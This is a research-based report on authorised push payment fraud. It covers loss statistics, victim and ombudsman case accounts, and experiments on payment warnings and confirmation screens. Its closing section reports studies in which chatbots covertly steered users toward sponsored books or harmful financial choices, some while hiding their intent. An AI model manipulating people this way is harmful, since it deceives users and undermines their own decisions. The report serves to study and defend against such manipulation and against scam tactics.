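Reported totals from the same study differ because they measure different things. In its press release, the EBA (2025) reports credit transfer losses of €2.2 billion, up 16%, whereas the €2.5 billion is the value of the fraudulent transfers themselves. The release adds that customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because scams tricked them into paying. Someone who is deceived into approving a payment can therefore end up bearing the loss. Legal opinion on this is changing, however, and the EBA and ECB acknowledge that customers can't automatically be assumed to have authorised a payment because they authenticated it.

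### The missing denominator

None of these figures measures how often a confirmation fails. Calculating that would require knowing how many deceived people reached the confirmation screen and how many of them turned back. UK Finance counts only the people who went ahead and lost money, not those who read a warning, became suspicious and closed the app.

The £576.4 million in losses is consistent with almost any level of protection. Losses would reach that amount if criminals tried to obtain about £640 million and confirmations and other controls stopped 10% of it, or if they tried to obtain about £5.8 billion and the controls stopped 90%.

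UK Finance publishes a prevention rate for unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of it in 2025 and lost £703.4 million, so they stopped about 70p of every £1 attempted. There is no equivalent for APP fraud, probably because banks can't rely on the customer to confirm that an attempt was fraudulent. A cardholder asked about a blocked fraudulent payment will say that they never made it, but the victim of an investment scam will say that the payment is theirs and that they want it to go through. If the customer then drops the payment, the bank may never find out whether the investment was fraudulent or genuine. UK Finance does estimate the money saved when branch staff call the police about a suspected scam, but very few APP payments go through a branch.

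In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch, a fraud detection company that partnered on the report, writes that scam attempts rose 62% in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions. APP cases across UK Finance's members rose only 7%. Together, these figures would mean that the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third. But BioCatch doesn't define an attempt there, the two figures cover different sets of banks, and the company sells products to stop such scams. Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't show whether confirmations, bank software or more cautious customers caused the fall.

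The fraud rates that the EBA and ECB publish don't measure how often deceived people approve a transfer, because they divide fraudulent transfers by all transfers. By number, about 0.002% of credit transfers in 2024 were fraudulent, or roughly one in 50,000. Completed fraud is therefore rare among ordinary payments, but the chance that a deceived person approves could still be anywhere from low to very high. Because fraud is so rare, a bank that wrongly stopped just one in 1,000 genuine transfers would block about 50 of them for every fraudulent transfer that now gets through. The fraud figures don't count these false refusals either, so they can't show whether a stricter confirmation would prevent enough fraud to justify them.

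## How victims describe approving a scam payment

Payment records show that deceived people approve scam payments, often several times, but not what they were thinking. For Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams*, the research agency Basis interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud in July and August 2022. A recruiter found them in its pool of research participants, five each for impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams. Each spent 90 minutes describing the scam in detail, and 17 of them had lost their money in the previous 18 months. Which? campaigns for victims to get refunds and used the interviews to support that campaign, so its interpretation deserves more caution than the victims' accounts.

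### How scammers built the belief

Many of the victims were already under strain when the criminal contacted them. Susan, 64, was caring for her father, who had recently left hospital, when she got a message from an unknown number. The sender posed as her daughter and claimed to have a new phone and a loan repayment that had been due the day before. Susan wondered what the loan was for but felt she couldn't go into it just then, and she paid. Oliver, 44, was rushing to a meeting when he paid £600 to a caller posing as the tax office. (Which? changed names where necessary.)

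The criminals behaved as victims would expect a trustworthy person to behave. The man who phoned Aliyah, 19, seemed to be calling from her bank branch. He gave her a crime reference number and named the police officer supposedly in charge. Ruth, 54, got a call from a man who asked security questions, as her bank would. Kevin, 59, met a woman online who liked every band, film and holiday destination he did.

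Victims also kept other people out of their decisions. Aliyah's caller told her the matter was private, so she asked her sister to leave the room. Remi, 30, kept quiet about an investment because the seller told him it was open to only ten people. This secrecy protected the scams, because several ended once someone else got involved. Katie's brother messaged her online boyfriend, who promptly blocked her. Lyla put £3,000 into an investment recommended in messages from her sister's hacked number, and learned it was a scam only when she asked her sister about it in person.

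Which? attributes the victims' trust to common biases, such as deferring to authority, liking people who resemble us and fearing a loss. That may be right, but the interviews can't test it, because Basis didn't interview anyone who got the same calls and hung up. Those people probably have the same biases.

### Checks that led back to the scammer

Several victims tested the story before they paid.

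| Victim | Check | Result | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyah | Compared the caller's number with the one on the bank's website | They matched | The caller had faked the number on her phone |
| Ruth | Asked how she could know the caller wasn't a fraudster | He listed her recent transactions | Someone outside the bank had got hold of them |
| Mark | Studied reviewers' profiles, looked up the business address and asked for proof | The reviewers and building looked real, and the seller sent photos and receipts | None of it showed that this seller would deliver |
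| Kevin | Quizzed the woman on obscure 1980s bands and checked that her number was from Chicago | She knew the answers, and it was | A fraudster could pass both tests |
| Sarah | Questioned the seller of a games console | He sent photos, a shop receipt and proof of address | He supplied all the evidence himself |

These tests were lenient because a fraudster could pass them nearly as easily as an honest person. The victims chose the tests themselves and wanted the truth, but most of the answers came from the criminal.

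Aliyah came closest to making a useful check. She compared the number on her caller display with the genuine one on the bank's website, but criminals can fake a caller display. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *How we helped with a complaint about a “safe account” scam* advises people to hang up and call the bank back on a trusted number, preferably from a different phone. If Aliyah had dialled the number on the website, she would probably have reached the real bank.

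Asking questions could even strengthen the scammer's influence over the victim. Ruth's caller praised her question before answering it. When Kevin asked the woman whether she was genuine, she said he was making her cry, and he felt guilty for doubting her.

### Reading the warning through the story

Ruth's caller described each screen of her banking app before it appeared. When he came to the fraud warning, he told her they needed to override it, and she sent £9,000. Aliyah's caller said that a warning would appear with the first instalment and that he would remove it for the next one. The warning disappeared because her bank didn't repeat it for a payee she had already paid, but she took its disappearance as proof that he controlled her account.

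Both women believed they were dealing with their bank, so they had already decided to pay when these warnings appeared. The callers then gave them an innocent explanation for the warning. Having predicted the warning correctly made the callers more credible. A correct prediction is often a good reason to trust someone, but this one wasn't, because anyone who knows the app can predict its screens, and the warning was equally likely whether or not the caller was genuine.

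An agent could have the same effect without lying. Suppose it tells the building firm's owner, "The bank will flag this account as new, because the supplier has changed banks." The owner then sees the flag as confirming the agent's explanation, although a fraudulent change of details would trigger it too.

### What happened when banks asked questions

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. Its decisions can draw on call recordings and messages as well as the victim's memory.

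The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) dealt with a couple, Mr and Mrs B, who had found a fake trading platform through a social media advert. They sent it money through accounts in their own names at other firms, so a payee-name check would have shown no mismatch. On 17 September 2024, Santander paused a £19,999 payment and phoned to ask what it was for. The fraudsters had coached the couple on how to answer, and Mrs B said the money was going into a savings account.

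The bank's employee then described a scam in which a broker has customers move money through their own accounts to buy crypto assets. Mrs B replied that she was "too scared" to invest in crypto. When the employee added that fraudsters ask people to lie to their bank, Mrs B denied that anyone had asked her to. After the call, she messaged the fraudster that the conversation had been hard to listen to because the employee had "pretty much summarised our situation with you guys!"

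A week later, Santander questioned an £11,000 payment. Mrs B said it was for foreign currency, then mentioned a possible second home abroad, and asked why the bank was so curious about her own money. The employee again described the scam but didn't persuade her. An investigator at the ombudsman service thought Santander should have asked the couple to come to a branch with evidence, and recommended a partial refund. The ombudsman rejected the complaint, reasoning that the fraudsters would have prepared the couple for the branch visit too.

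The ombudsman attributed the couple's persistence to trust in the fraudsters, but also noted how intent they were on getting their money released from the platform. That desire could keep people paying even when they have serious doubts. To take invented figures, if someone thinks paying £11,000 might release £100,000, the payment is worth making at any probability above 11%, so a good warning could halve their confidence without changing their decision.

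Starling Bank's warning to another customer, Mr S, described the wrong scam. He had seen an advert for a savings account paying about 5.6%, and on 21 September 2024 he sent £10,000 to criminals posing as a genuine bank. He entered his own name as the payee, and the name check couldn't confirm it. After he answered several questions in the app, Starling warned him that banks never tell customers to move money to a new "safe" account. But he was moving his money to get a better interest rate, and nobody had told him it was in danger. A second warning told him to verify who he was paying but didn't explain how.

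Mr S had looked up the bank in the official company register, and said he had called the financial regulator to check its registration number, which the criminals had copied from the real bank. His checks established that the bank existed, but not that he was dealing with it. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that his belief in the scam had persisted through these checks, and that neither warning was specific enough to be effective. It ordered Starling to refund the £10,000 with interest. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Open response to Which?, Age UK, Victim Support and Trading Standards* (2023) similarly said that, under the mandatory refund scheme, banks couldn't reject a claim just because the customer had ignored a generic warning.

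The ombudsman also thought a phone call would have exposed the scam, because Mr S would have learned from Starling that his money was going to a different bank. Mr and Mrs B's transfers went exactly where the couple intended, so Santander had no such fact to contradict their story and depended on their answers to find out the real purpose.

### When a call or warning worked

Santander phoned a customer called Miss M about a payment she had attempted earlier that day, and the conversation made it clear that she had probably been speaking to a fraudster. All the payments she later disputed had already gone through by then. Santander argued that an earlier call might not have helped, because she might have lied or carried on anyway. The Financial Ombudsman Service disagreed and found that a call before her fourth payment would have uncovered the scam.

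An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service found that one of Santander's later warnings had "resonated" with a job scam victim, whom the scammer hadn't coached. The investigator concluded that the bank could have exposed the scam by stepping in at the victim's fifth payment, which was for £3,000.

Coaching may explain why Santander's questions failed with Mrs B and its warning worked in the job scam, but with so few cases, other differences could also explain it. The Financial Ombudsman Service has told banks that they can't always take a customer's explanation at face value, because fraudsters often tell victims to mislead their bank. Asking customers directly whether they have been coached is unlikely to solve this. The Ombudsman describes a Co-op case in which a customer denied on the phone that anyone had coached her or told her to lie, and more scam payments followed.

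Stopping one payment doesn't necessarily end a scam. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes a man who was making payments with the reference "Alice". His daughter spoke to HSBC about them, and a few days later the bank cancelled a payment its systems had flagged. He kept paying until his comments worried branch staff, who intervened. By then he had sent £24,116, nearly all of it after his daughter's call.

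### Hindsight and missing cases

By the time victims describe approving a payment, they know it was a scam. They may remember a passing doubt as more serious than it was, or the scammer as more convincing, because that makes the loss easier to live with. Refunds could also depend on whether the victim had taken reasonable care, which gave victims a reason to remember checks and forget shortcuts. Mrs B's message is unusually good evidence because she wrote it straight after the call, to someone she still trusted. It shows that she heard the warning, understood it and recognised her own situation, so inattention can't explain why she continued.

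The ombudsman's conclusions also involve hindsight, because the ombudsman has to guess what a different warning or call would have achieved. In the Santander case, the investigator and the ombudsman reached opposite conclusions about the effect a branch visit would have had.

Many victims never appear in this kind of evidence. Which? set a minimum loss of £500, whereas 60% of recent victims in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) had lost less than £200. About a quarter had not reported the fraud to anyone. Even fewer victims complain to the ombudsman. MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* puts complaints about authorised scam payments at around 20,000, about 8% of the APP cases UK Finance counted that year, although the complaints also cover some card payments.

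The interviews and complaints, like the payment figures, leave out people who read a warning and stopped in time, so they can show how warnings fail but not how often.

### Why unchanged warnings become wallpaper

UK Finance's *Tech and telco warnings research* uses consumer research to set out nine guidelines intended to stop people overlooking warnings. It was part of a programme that followed a 2022 review of warnings for the Lending Standards Board. Some of the guidelines are meant to help customers notice and understand the warning, by using colours and symbols that people associate with warnings, writing firmly in plain English, saying that the customer could lose their money, and refreshing the warning regularly. Others are meant to make the warning relevant, by tailoring it to the type of scam or purchase, explaining why the bank sees a risk, and sharing comparable examples with enough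 empathy that people can admit to a problem. The rest are to create a pause, for example with very specific questions or a hold on the payment, and to give the customer a specific way to check whether the payment is legitimate.

The advice to refresh warnings is meant to counter habituation. UK Finance found that people get used to a warning's language, tone and look until it becomes "wallpaper". In Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, the consumer psychologist Patrick Fagan likewise says that customers may ignore warnings that have become "part of the furniture".

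New wording or colours might have made a hurried customer like Oliver stop and look. They would have done less for Ruth, whose caller was discussing each screen with her. Santander's calls to Mrs B already followed much of the advice, since the employees asked specific questions and described her scam closely. The guideline about a specific action looks more promising for people in her position, if the action brings in information the scammer doesn't control. In experiments, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) found that redesigned prompts to act reduced fraud much more than traditional warnings did, which gives some support to this emphasis on action.

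UK Finance also suggests warning people earlier, by having dating apps show occasional advice between profiles, so that users learn the signs of a romance scam before they are "in too deep". At that stage, they don't yet trust a scammer who could explain the warning away.

### Two surveys on warnings and delays

The Payment Systems Regulator's survey appears to show strong support for slower payments. FF News' press release *Banks' Scam Warnings Failing to Stop Customers from Taking Risks* seems to suggest the opposite. It reports on a survey that Tunic Pay, which sells fraud prevention technology to banks, commissioned from the polling company Opinium.

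| | Regulator's survey | Opinium survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Payment Systems Regulator | Tunic Pay |
| Date | August 2025 | Published November 2024 |
| Sample | 1,448 UK adults, online | 2,000 UK adults |
| Delays | 83% are happy to accept "slight delays" if their payments are secure and they are protected from fraud | 75% don't think that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours is an effective way to prevent fraud |
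| Other answers | 34% put speed among their three priorities when choosing how to pay | 33% say they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying |

The answers are compatible because the questions were different. The regulator asked whether people would accept a short wait if it kept them safe, which assumed the wait would work. Opinium asked whether a much longer wait would work. Someone can gladly wait ten minutes for real protection and still doubt that a three-day hold would stop a determined fraudster.

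The headline figures also need care. The Payment Systems Regulator interviewed a representative sample of 1,012 adults and then added recent victims, which probably explains the larger base of 1,448. Adding them makes little difference to the 83%, because 81% of victims agreed too. The "third" in the Opinium survey may be people who read every warning, since FF News uses that wording when it compares customers of different banks. Some of the others may read warnings occasionally, so the figures don't fully support Tunic Pay's claim that two in three people aren't paying attention. Tunic Pay also benefits if banks conclude that warnings and delays don't work.

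Public opinion can't show whether delays or calls work. 73% of Opinium's respondents doubted that making customers phone their bank was effective, yet a call from the bank uncovered Miss M's scam. Both surveys also asked about fraud in general, and most respondents probably weren't being scammed at the time. Ruth might well have told a pollster that she would accept a delay to keep her money safe. But on the afternoon of the call, she believed the transfer would keep it safe, and a delay would have seemed to put it at risk.

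## Experiments on payment warnings and confirmation screens

An experiment can count the people who abandon a fraudulent payment, because the researchers know which requests are false and see every decision. Assigning screens at random also lets them separate the effect of a screen from differences between the people using it. This would be hard in a live banking app, where scams are so rare that a trial might need many millions of payments. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, therefore used a simulated app. The work was commissioned and funded by the UK's open banking standards body, which the largest banks fund through a levy.

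### Three payments and eight versions of an app

Participants decided whether to make three payments: an invoice for remodelling a kitchen, a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace, and overdue tax to HMRC, the UK tax authority. For each one, they read a description, looked at evidence such as an email or invoice, and then paid or cancelled in the app. One of the three requests was always a scam, and the researchers randomised which one and the order of the tasks. The scam version shared most of its details with the genuine one but contained clues, such as a sender's address that didn't quite match earlier emails.

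Akesson and colleagues recruited 15,888 UK adults, and 8,958 of them completed all three tasks. They report that the groups were statistically balanced, but so many dropouts could still have introduced some bias.

The ordinary screen, with its standard warnings, closely followed Santander's app. The researchers made three changes to it and tested every combination, which gave eight versions. The first change added extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when the app rated it as risky. The second added messages about how much money the person could lose. The third added clear buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank.

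Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), a preliminary report on the experiment, describes the incentives. Participants earned half the value of any genuine request they paid and lost the full value of any scam they paid. Cancelling a scam cost nothing, but cancelling a genuine request incurred a stated penalty. In the tax task, the bill was £1,345.90 and the penalty was £5,000, so paying was the better choice if the request had even a 19% chance of being genuine. For the building firm's owner, the threshold was 96%. The incentives therefore favoured paying, but only weakly, because £1,000 in the survey was worth £1 in real money and nobody could finish below zero.

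### What reduced scam payments

| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary + loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Ordinary + buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary + loss messages + buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based + loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based + buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based + loss messages + buttons | 6% | 49% |

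Risk-based warnings alone had no significant effect on scam payments, though people completed more genuine payments with them. Adding loss messages to the ordinary screen cut the share of participants who paid the scam from 22% to 18%. This effect had disappeared by the third task, but the buttons still worked. With both risk-based warnings and buttons, scam payments fell from 27% to 5% when the scam came first, and from 18% to 1% when it came third.

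The buttons alone made people cancel more payments, both scam and genuine. When risk-based warnings were added, people paid fewer scams and completed more genuine payments. One likely reason is that a warning helps people identify suspicious payments only if it doesn't appear on every payment. But people apparently also needed an easy way to act on the warning. Akesson and colleagues suggest that the buttons reminded participants that they could stop. Open Banking adds that the risk-based version mostly removed unnecessary warnings from safe payments, and that its warnings on risky ones may not have been convincing enough.

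The laptop scam was the most successful, deceiving 33% of those who saw it on the ordinary screen, compared with 17% for the tax scam and 16% for the kitchen invoice. Risk-based warnings with buttons cut these figures to 5%, 3% and 3%. Risk-based warnings with loss messages had mixed effects that an average would hide. Compared with the ordinary screen, they reduced payments to the kitchen scam by six percentage points but raised payments to the laptop scam by eight. Some of this could be chance, because there were so many comparisons.

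The simulated risk assessment also never missed a scam. For some participants it made no errors, and for the rest its only errors were false alarms on genuine payments. Real banks' software does miss scams, so the 4% figure depends on better detection than banks have.

In a second experiment, participants started a payment in a separate app and then authorised it in their bank's app, which is closer to how an owner might approve a payment that an agent has prepared. About 20% made the scam payment when the bank's app showed both the payee-name check and a notice linked to the industry's refund code. About 21% did when the first app showed both, and about 26% did when the first app showed the name check and the bank's app showed the notice. Splitting the two between apps may therefore be worse than showing both in either one. These results from Open Banking are preliminary, based on about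 1,500 of a planned 3,000 participants.

### What the best design would cost

In the experiment, one request in three was a scam. Suppose instead that a bank handles 10,000 payment requests, ten of which are scams. If its customers behaved like the participants, they would pay about 2.2 of the scams on the ordinary screen and 0.4 with risk-based warnings and buttons. Adding both the warnings and the buttons would therefore stop about two more scams but lose about 700 genuine payments, or roughly 380 for each scam stopped. Adding only the buttons would lose about 1,200 genuine payments for each scam stopped, and adding only the loss messages about 1,500.

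At the average UK loss of about £2,300 per case, the best design would pay for itself only if each lost genuine payment cost less than about £6. For £4,800 invoices like the building firm's, the limit would be about £12. Under the earlier assumption that refusing a genuine payment costs the owner £200, the design would cost the firm far more than it saved.

Ten scams in 10,000 payments may be an overestimate. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), fraud of all kinds affected about one in 10,000 payment transactions. That figure counts successful fraud, so if 22% of attempts succeed, as in the experiment, it would correspond to four or five attempts per 10,000 payments. The best design would then stop fewer than one of those attempts and still lose about 700 genuine payments.

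Akesson and colleagues think the loss of genuine payments is overstated, because the instructions said that some requests might not be legitimate, which probably made people more cautious. Open Banking adds that some of the genuine requests may have looked suspicious. Both explanations are plausible, because participants turned down 43% of genuine payments even on the ordinary screen, a rate that bank customers wouldn't tolerate in practice. The experiment also didn't allow for people who save a genuine payment for later and make it the next day.

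A bank could block even fewer genuine payments by showing the buttons only on payments that its software flags. If the software flagged one payment in 100, the buttons could block at most 100 genuine payments in 10,000, but they would not stop scams the software missed.

### Suspicious participants and an absent scammer

Telling participants that one of their three payments might be a fraud probably inflated the loss of genuine payments, but it probably also helped them spot scams. Few customers normally have that suspicion when they make a payment. The participants also had the clues in front of them and spent about seven minutes on each task. Real victims may approve a payment in seconds, and a criminal may have hidden the clues from them.

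Criminals had coached Ruth and Mrs B, but nobody coached the participants in the experiment, so a participant with doubts could press a button without anyone arguing. A cancel button should help most in that situation, because it gives an uneasy person a way out. Mrs B understood the warning and still wanted the payment to go through, so a clearer cancel button would probably have made little difference to her. The button for calling the bank might do more for someone who is convinced, but the experiment tested the three buttons together.

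### Payment studies since 2023

Gulesci (2024) registered a trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, with researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to compare four screens in a simulated app: a standard one, one with general fraud tips, one with tips about the particular scam, and one with a visual warning. They planned to assign 750 people to each screen, enough to detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points, so the trial could only just detect an effect as large as that of the loss messages. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, contains no results.

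*Caught in the Net* (Us-Salam, Jose and Kelly, 2026) gives indirect support for the tips. In its survey of nearly 3,000 adults in Ireland, knowledge about fraud predicted less experience of it, while general financial knowledge didn't. But people who know about fraud may be more careful in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that a tip just before payment would protect anyone.

*To Pay or Not to Pay?* (2026) had 46 people in India use a simulated app for the country's instant payment system. Each person worked through five of ten scenarios, which included both fraudulent and genuine payments. They made the right decision 83% of the time when the app displayed a warning or trust signal, and 65% of the time when it didn't. These figures combine scams stopped with genuine payments allowed, so they don't show the trade-off between the two. In interviews, participants described assessing the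 risk and then overriding their assessment because they trusted the recipient or needed the transaction. They preferred badges showing how far to trust a recipient. A badge could help if the payment system issues it on good evidence, but a fraudster who obtained one would gain a great deal.

Outside experiments, NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing alerts. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these payments were scams, how many customers would have stopped anyway, or how many paid through another bank. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, acknowledges that relatively little research has tested whether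 such measures work in practice.

### How quickly attention fades

The three payment tasks took about 20 minutes, but people see bank and agent prompts for years. To measure the effect of repetition, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with further ones.

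In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. Participants saw 260 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, which is far from normal use, and the experiment did not measure their decisions.

Their second experiment measured students' decisions over three weeks. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had passed a quiz on them. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings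 a day, roughly a third of which listed a risky permission.

Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55%. They still cared about the risks, since students in the experiment rated the risky permissions about six out of seven for concern at the end. Some may have learned that installing a risky app had no visible consequences and sensibly paid less attention. But students whose warnings kept changing in appearance could have learned the same thing, and their rejection rate fell only to 76%. The unchanging appearance therefore seems to explain a good part of the decline.

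A confirmation step is weaker if people don't notice when the details change in a familiar dialog box. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Someone approving the fortieth payment request of the day could easily miss a new account number in the same way.

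Habits can also carry over from other software. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a research review, describes people remembering earlier warnings and responding the same way on other websites. So when an agent first asks for confirmation, the user may already have spent years clicking through similar boxes.

### Why browser warnings did better

The laboratory results had led many security experts to expect little from warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this expectation using more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw in ordinary browsing. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (the use of fake messages or sites to steal information), a quarter of Chrome's equivalent warnings, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections.

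These figures show that people often obey a warning, but not whether they were right to. Some who continued may have known that the site was safe. The comparison with payment approvals is also limited because a web user usually loses very little by stopping, and no one on the phone is urging them to continue. However, according to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies still find that users dismiss security and privacy notices more often than is desirable.

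Browser warnings about malware and phishing may get better results because they appear when the browser has evidence against a particular site. Axiom Economics similarly recommends fewer payment warnings, aimed at high-risk transactions and paired with clear options to act. This should reduce habituation and disrupt fewer genuine payments, if the bank can tell which transactions are risky.

### Varied prompts and forced attention

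Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, but keeping up the changes takes work. Vance and colleagues used 16 designs, half of them animated, and introduced a new set every few days. *APOLLO* (2024) reported that no browser or email program was known to use such varied warnings against phishing. Variation also adds no information about the request, so the owner may read the account number but still be unable to judge it.

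Other designs make the person do something before continuing. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Participants played an office worker handling 14 emails, three of which contained phishing links. The inspection tasks made them pick out, highlight or retype the part of the web address that identifies the site. If their answer didn't match the link, they saw a page showing the mismatch and chose whether to continue. The table gives the results for the 1,573 American participants.

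| After clicking a link | Phishing links followed | Genuine links followed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 74% | 91% |
| Page showing the address and asking for confirmation | 57% | 88% |
| Dragging parts of the address into place, then confirming | 61% | 89% |
| Inspection task | 35% | 82% |

The plain confirmation page is the closest equivalent to a single approval. It prevented about a quarter of the phishing visits that would otherwise have happened. Dragging pieces of the address took more effort and worked no better. The inspection tasks probably did better because they could show people that a link led somewhere other than where they expected. Retyping worked especially well against misspelled addresses, cutting successful phishing from 79% to 17%, because people tended to type the name they expected.

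Lain and colleagues found that the fall in visits to genuine sites was not statistically significant. If the fall is real, and ten in every 10,000 links are phishing links, the inspection tasks would prevent about four visits to phishing sites and about 850 visits to genuine ones. The tasks also slowed people by seven to ten seconds on average. The researchers recommend using them sparingly, in settings that need more security.

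Among people who retyped a phishing address incorrectly and saw the mismatch notice, 45% chose to continue. The method also requires people to know the right address. An owner who retypes an account number from a criminal's invoice will enter the criminal's number, and no mismatch will appear. There is also no mismatch to find when the investment itself is fictitious. Each participant spent no more than 15 minutes on the emails, so the experiment can't show whether people would still do the tasks attentively after three weeks.

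## Experiments on how AI wording, summaries and timing change decisions

Participants in the payment experiments only read fixed screens, whereas an AI agent can argue against a person's doubts and choose which facts they read. Researchers have tested this in conversations about shopping, investing, politics and charity, but in most of these experiments participants ended by giving an opinion or making a small purchase, not by approving an action.

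### Steering a choice through wording

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the cleanest test of wording in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular US ebook readers to choose a book, which the participants expected to receive. Software picked one in five books at random as "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

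| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would give 20%, so putting the sponsored books first made little difference. The chatbots in the second and third rows had the same layout, so the 34-percentage-point gap came from what they wrote. The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect. When the chatbot promoted books without labels, only 22% of participants said they had noticed any steering, and this fell to 15% when it also had to hide its intent. But hiding its intent reduced its influence by about 20 points, so an agent that has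 to avoid suspicion may be less persuasive.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could move people towards options that were clearly bad for them, though the choices were hypothetical. The 233 participants discussed either purchases or emotional problems with a chatbot, and each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, a chatbot with a hidden aim moved people to a harmful option in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for a neutral chatbot. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, so the gap is between 26 and 33 points.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Most participants still called the manipulative chatbot helpful.

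A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had an undisclosed goal. The control group read cards that were just as one-sided, which made the comparison tougher. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Among those who initially favoured the fund the researchers were arguing against, 62% of the people who talked to the model switched, compared with 35% of those who read the cards.

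Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, raised that 62% only to 65%. Sabour and colleagues found that giving their chatbot a list of established tactics did not measurably change how often people chose badly. In Akbulut and colleagues' political conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less success. A filter that looks for manipulative language would therefore miss much of the influence, because an agent with a hidden aim can exert most of its influence in an ordinary helpful tone.

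### Why more claims persuade more

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI messages persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the message to the person added less than one point.

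Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% with one model and 52% with another, which implies that the written message moved people by about 7 points. A short explanation on a confirmation screen resembles the written message. An agent that the owner can question in a chat window could have the larger effect of conversation.

The facts didn't have to be true to persuade people, and methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, whom the AI beat by 4.6 points. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner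 had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

If this carries over to payments, an agent that gives the building firm's owner ten specific reasons to pay will be more persuasive than one that gives three, and the owner won't be able to tell which reasons are false by reading them. This is another reason to limit how much of the screen an agent can fill.

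### Summaries that shift tone or leave things out

A summary can mislead even when the model has no hidden aim. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases, mostly by changing to or from neutral. Complete reversals, such as a positive summary of a negative review, occurred in at most 4% of any model's review summaries and less than 1% of its interview summaries. About 6% of summaries also favored the beginning of the text noticeably over its middle, which matters if a contract's awkward terms come later.

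These models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, so current agents may well do better. The flattening of tone also appears when people write with AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of AI to write an essay on whether money buys happiness raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9%. But neither result shows that anyone decided differently. Alessa and colleagues assume, based on older psychological research with people, that a change of framing affects readers, but they didn't test this.

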